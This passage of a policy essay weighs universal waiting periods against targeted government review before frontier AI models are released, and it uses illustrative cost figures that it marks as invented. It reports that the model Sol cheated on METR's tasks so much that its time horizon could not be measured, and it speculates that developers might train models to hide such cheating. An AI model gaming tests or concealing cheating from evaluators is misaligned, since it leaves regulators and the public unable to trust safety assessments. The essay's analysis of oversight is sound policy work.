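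The evaluation of Sol was not fully independent either. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) attributes the field's lack of stable scientific consensus to the rapid pace of change. It also notes that a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Testers therefore can't examine every dangerous use in advance. These findings don't yield a figure for sensitivity, but they make a value close to 100 percent hard to believe.

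In the earlier model, a less sensitive screen strengthens the case for making everyone wait. That makes sense for guns, because a suicidal crisis may pass during the wait even if nobody notices it. But a dangerous AI model does not become safer just because its release is delayed by 30 days. If the wait helps only because officials test the model, poor tests make both the universal wait and the screen less effective. Low sensitivity therefore favours a universal wait for AI only if the extra time improves the tests or helps in some other way.

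### What the days are for

Of the ways to use a waiting period, preparing defenders depends least on the tests, because a company with early access to a model can repair its software whatever officials conclude. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70 percent of the time, so early access to such a model could be very useful to defenders.

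There is little public evidence on how long these repairs take. Security researchers who find a flaw commonly give the software's maker 90 days to repair it before they publish the details. This suggests a 30-day wait would be too short for many repairs. Users then have to install the new version, which may take longer in a hospital or power plant that can't easily switch its systems off.

Improving a model's safeguards may also take more than a month. Anthropic has given itself six extra weeks for safety work, and Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Reports differ on what Anthropic delayed by six weeks. Johnson describes a delay to the release of its latest model, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company moved the early training of its next model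 from November to January and separately paused new releases.

According to Scripps News, Anthropic is using the six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and to set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft. Amodei called the delay a proactive step and said no particular risk had prompted it. The six weeks are therefore Anthropic's estimate of how long useful work will take, and nobody yet knows whether it is right.

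Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using any newly trained model to research future ones. This wait is universal within the company, and it covers internal research, which a wait before public release would not cover. It will achieve little unless staff examine the model during those two weeks.

More time removes only some obstacles to testing. An extra month might have let METR repair the tasks that Sol had exploited, but it would not have given METR access to OpenAI's internal systems. A law that sets a waiting period without specifying what testers may see could therefore lengthen the review without helping testers find anything more.

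### What delay costs

The best available count of delayed releases comes from GovAI. Of the releases it studied, companies delayed or withheld 11 percent in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the United States. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. Another nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or a lack of support for local languages. Meta had the highest rates, delaying or withholding about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

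*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that study co-author John Lidiard wants policymakers to consider such delays when they design AI rules. That is sensible, but the study provides little evidence about how burdensome a fixed review would be. Data protection law doesn't make companies wait a set number of days. GovAI suggests that the law caused more delays in the EU than in the UK because EU regulators enforced it more aggressively and were slower to explain how it applied to language models. A 30-day review with clear rules might cause much less uncertainty.

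GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release, although the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period. The researchers judged the causes of delays from public sources, and the study has not had formal peer review.

The study also counts delays without estimating what users lost. The EU had to wait for the top-ranked model at the time only once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late. Software developers in the EU had access to the model as soon as those in the US. Someone who used a slightly weaker chatbot for ten weeks probably lost little, but a hospital that could have used a new model to find a security flaw in its network might lose much more.

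Delays also became less common. GovAI found no publicly released model that companies delayed or withheld from either market in the first five months of 2026, and suggests that American security policy may now be the greater barrier to European access.

When a developer delays a release, part of its loss is a rival's gain. Suppose a month's delay costs a company $200 million in profit, of which $150 million goes to competitors. The industry as a whole then loses only $50 million, though users lose something too. If every leading developer has to wait equally long, each may lose few customers to the others. Universal waits under abortion and gun laws don't have this advantage, because patients and gun buyers are not competing with one another.

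### Releases that nobody can take back

A developer can withdraw a model hosted on its own computers, but not an open one. According to CEPS, the US government ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide three days after Fable 5's release.

Open release also makes harm harder to notice. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that developers can't observe incidents involving an open model. A duty to report incidents therefore does little to reveal harm from open models.

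Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage a month for as long as it is available. If it is a hosted model and the developer withdraws it after one month, the expected damage is $10 million. If it is open and defences take two years to catch up, the expected damage is $240 million. A review that catches half of such dangers would save an expected $5 million in the hosted case and $120 million in the open one. If the delay costs $50 million, the review is worth it only for the open model.

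The difference shrinks if thieves can copy a hosted model's weights, or if the harm happens within hours. A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid on the first day has done its damage by the time the company withdraws the model. But for slower harms, early use of a hosted model provides evidence that a wait before release would not, and the company can still act on that evidence.

### The case for mandatory vetting

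Sexton argues that the government should have to review every frontier model before release and block any that fails. In his view, the government can already stop releases, but it does so without rules. He says the order against Fable 5 came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations.

Sexton adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but received very different treatment. He bases the claim of similar capabilities on a comparison of how well the two models write software, which is weak evidence that they were equally dangerous. But his broader complaint, that officials decide without a stated standard, does not depend on that comparison.

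A compulsory process would also stop developers from withdrawing whenever a review became inconvenient. Sexton wants decisions to block a model to be time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible, and he would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. He compares this process with the vetting of cars, medicines and nuclear energy. The car comparison is loose, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles before selling them. Medicines are a closer match, but the Food and Drug Administration can judge them by clinical trials, while AI testers lack an equally settled method.

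Sexton concedes that agencies can take years to act while developers release new models every few months, and that a president could use control over releases for reasons other than safety.

### Competitiveness and political discretion

Opponents of mandatory delays can cite Anthropic's own account, in which Amodei called its delays "costly" and suggested that the company would not stand by while competitors passed it. Anthropic has also had shareholders to satisfy since its stock market debut on 19 November. It was valued at $2 trillion on the first day, but that later fell to about $1.3 trillion.

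A common rule would delay all American developers, but it would not slow a Chinese company that releases its models outside the United States. A 30-day wait could eliminate the American lead if that company is a month behind, but it would matter much less if the company is a year behind.

Delays before release might hurt smaller companies more than the leaders. Khan compares pre-release audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. A large company can sell its existing models while it waits, but a startup with one product may run out of money. A government could reduce this burden by paying for the tests, though the startup would still lose time.

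Political discretion is a separate worry. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the administration's unpublished framework as a "de facto" licensing system, though participation is officially voluntary. Two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*) that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money.

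This objection is stronger against targeted review than against a fixed wait. An official who dislikes a company can find reasons to call its model suspicious, but a 14-day rule leaves that official little discretion as long as it applies to everyone. The fixed wait for sterilisation has the same advantage over a doctor's judgement. Officials regain discretion when they can move the threshold or extend the wait, so those decisions need published reasons and a way to appeal.

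### When reviewers run out of time

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a compulsory federal evaluation in which the evaluator would have no power to block a release. If the evaluator missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Khan objects that such a rule would constrain developers least when the evaluator was busiest.

The Associated Press reports that CAISSI, which would do the work, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Sexton puts the figure at $15 million and wants it raised to at least $100 million. Khan thinks that even at $100 million the main difficulty would be hiring experts, because AI companies pay so much more. The computing power for tests is comparatively cheap.

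The centre does have some capacity. According to the newsletter AI Central, it has reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The four companies in GovAI's study averaged about 47 releases a year, most of which would probably not need a full review. Khan counts only about five frontier developers and suggests that the government could test their models itself instead of building an industry of private assessors.

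Still, a modest shortage of review capacity can sharply reduce the share of dangerous models that are caught. Suppose that 36 models a year need a 30-day review and the centre can examine two at a time. It will finish about 24, and a third of the models will be released unexamined. Tests that would catch 60 percent of dangerous models will then catch only 40 percent overall. A developer that expects a bad result could make this worse by submitting its model when the centre is busiest.

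Khan suggests giving the evaluator a time-limited extension when it misses its deadline, instead of permitting the release automatically. That would protect the public more but also delay developers more. It would help with a temporary backlog, but if the evaluator is always short of staff, every review will take the extra time and some models will still be released unexamined.

### A short wait for all and a longer one for some

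A combined design would make every model above a threshold wait briefly and let officials extend the wait if they stated what they had found. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained or even released it. That is a reason to base the threshold on computing power, as the FRONTIER Act does.

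The law would also have to define what counts as a new model. The American AI Security Act would require another review after "substantial modifications", according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Reviewers will have too much to do if that phrase covers minor updates, but if it is too narrow, a developer could submit a weak version and improve it afterwards without another review.

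Suppose that 40 releases a year are above the threshold and one in 100 of them is dangerous. A short wait costs $20 million per release, a long review costs $200 million per release, and testing costs $100 million a year in total. Under the targeted and combined designs, officials choose four releases a year for a long review. These figures and the detection rates in the table are invented.

| Design | Dangerous releases caught | Cost per year | Cost per dangerous release caught |
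|---|---|---|---|
| Long review only for models flagged without a wait | 20% | $0.9 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Short wait for all, long review for four | 50% | $1.7 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Long review for all | 80% | $8.1 billion | $25.3 billion |

The combined design costs the least per dangerous release caught, at $8.5 billion. That equals about 620 lives at the value per life used earlier for gun waits, so the design would be worthwhile if each catch prevented a disaster larger than that. Extending the long review to everyone would catch more dangerous releases, but each additional catch would cost about $53 billion.

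The result depends on how much testers learn during the short wait. If the wait raised the detection rate only from 20 to 25 percent, each additional dangerous model caught would cost $40 billion. The benefit would also be smaller if a rival released an equally dangerous model a few months later, because the review would have only postponed the harm.

The rule for missed deadlines could depend on whether the developer can undo the release. If officials missed the deadline, a hosted model could go ahead, since they could still order its withdrawal, while an open model could stay blocked for one further fixed period. Slow reviews would then mainly delay the releases where a mistake is hardest to correct, but this would burden open developers more, and some of them are small.

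The hardest question for this design is whether an inconclusive test should be enough to extend the wait. METR could not measure Sol's time horizon reliably because the model cheated so much. If officials can extend the wait only when they have found a danger, a model that defeats the tests will be released on schedule. If uncertainty is enough, officials might extend most reviews, and nearly every developer will face a long wait. A law could allow one extension for an inconclusive result and require evidence of danger for any further delay. Developers would then have a reason to submit models that testers can measure, although some might instead train their models to hide cheating better.
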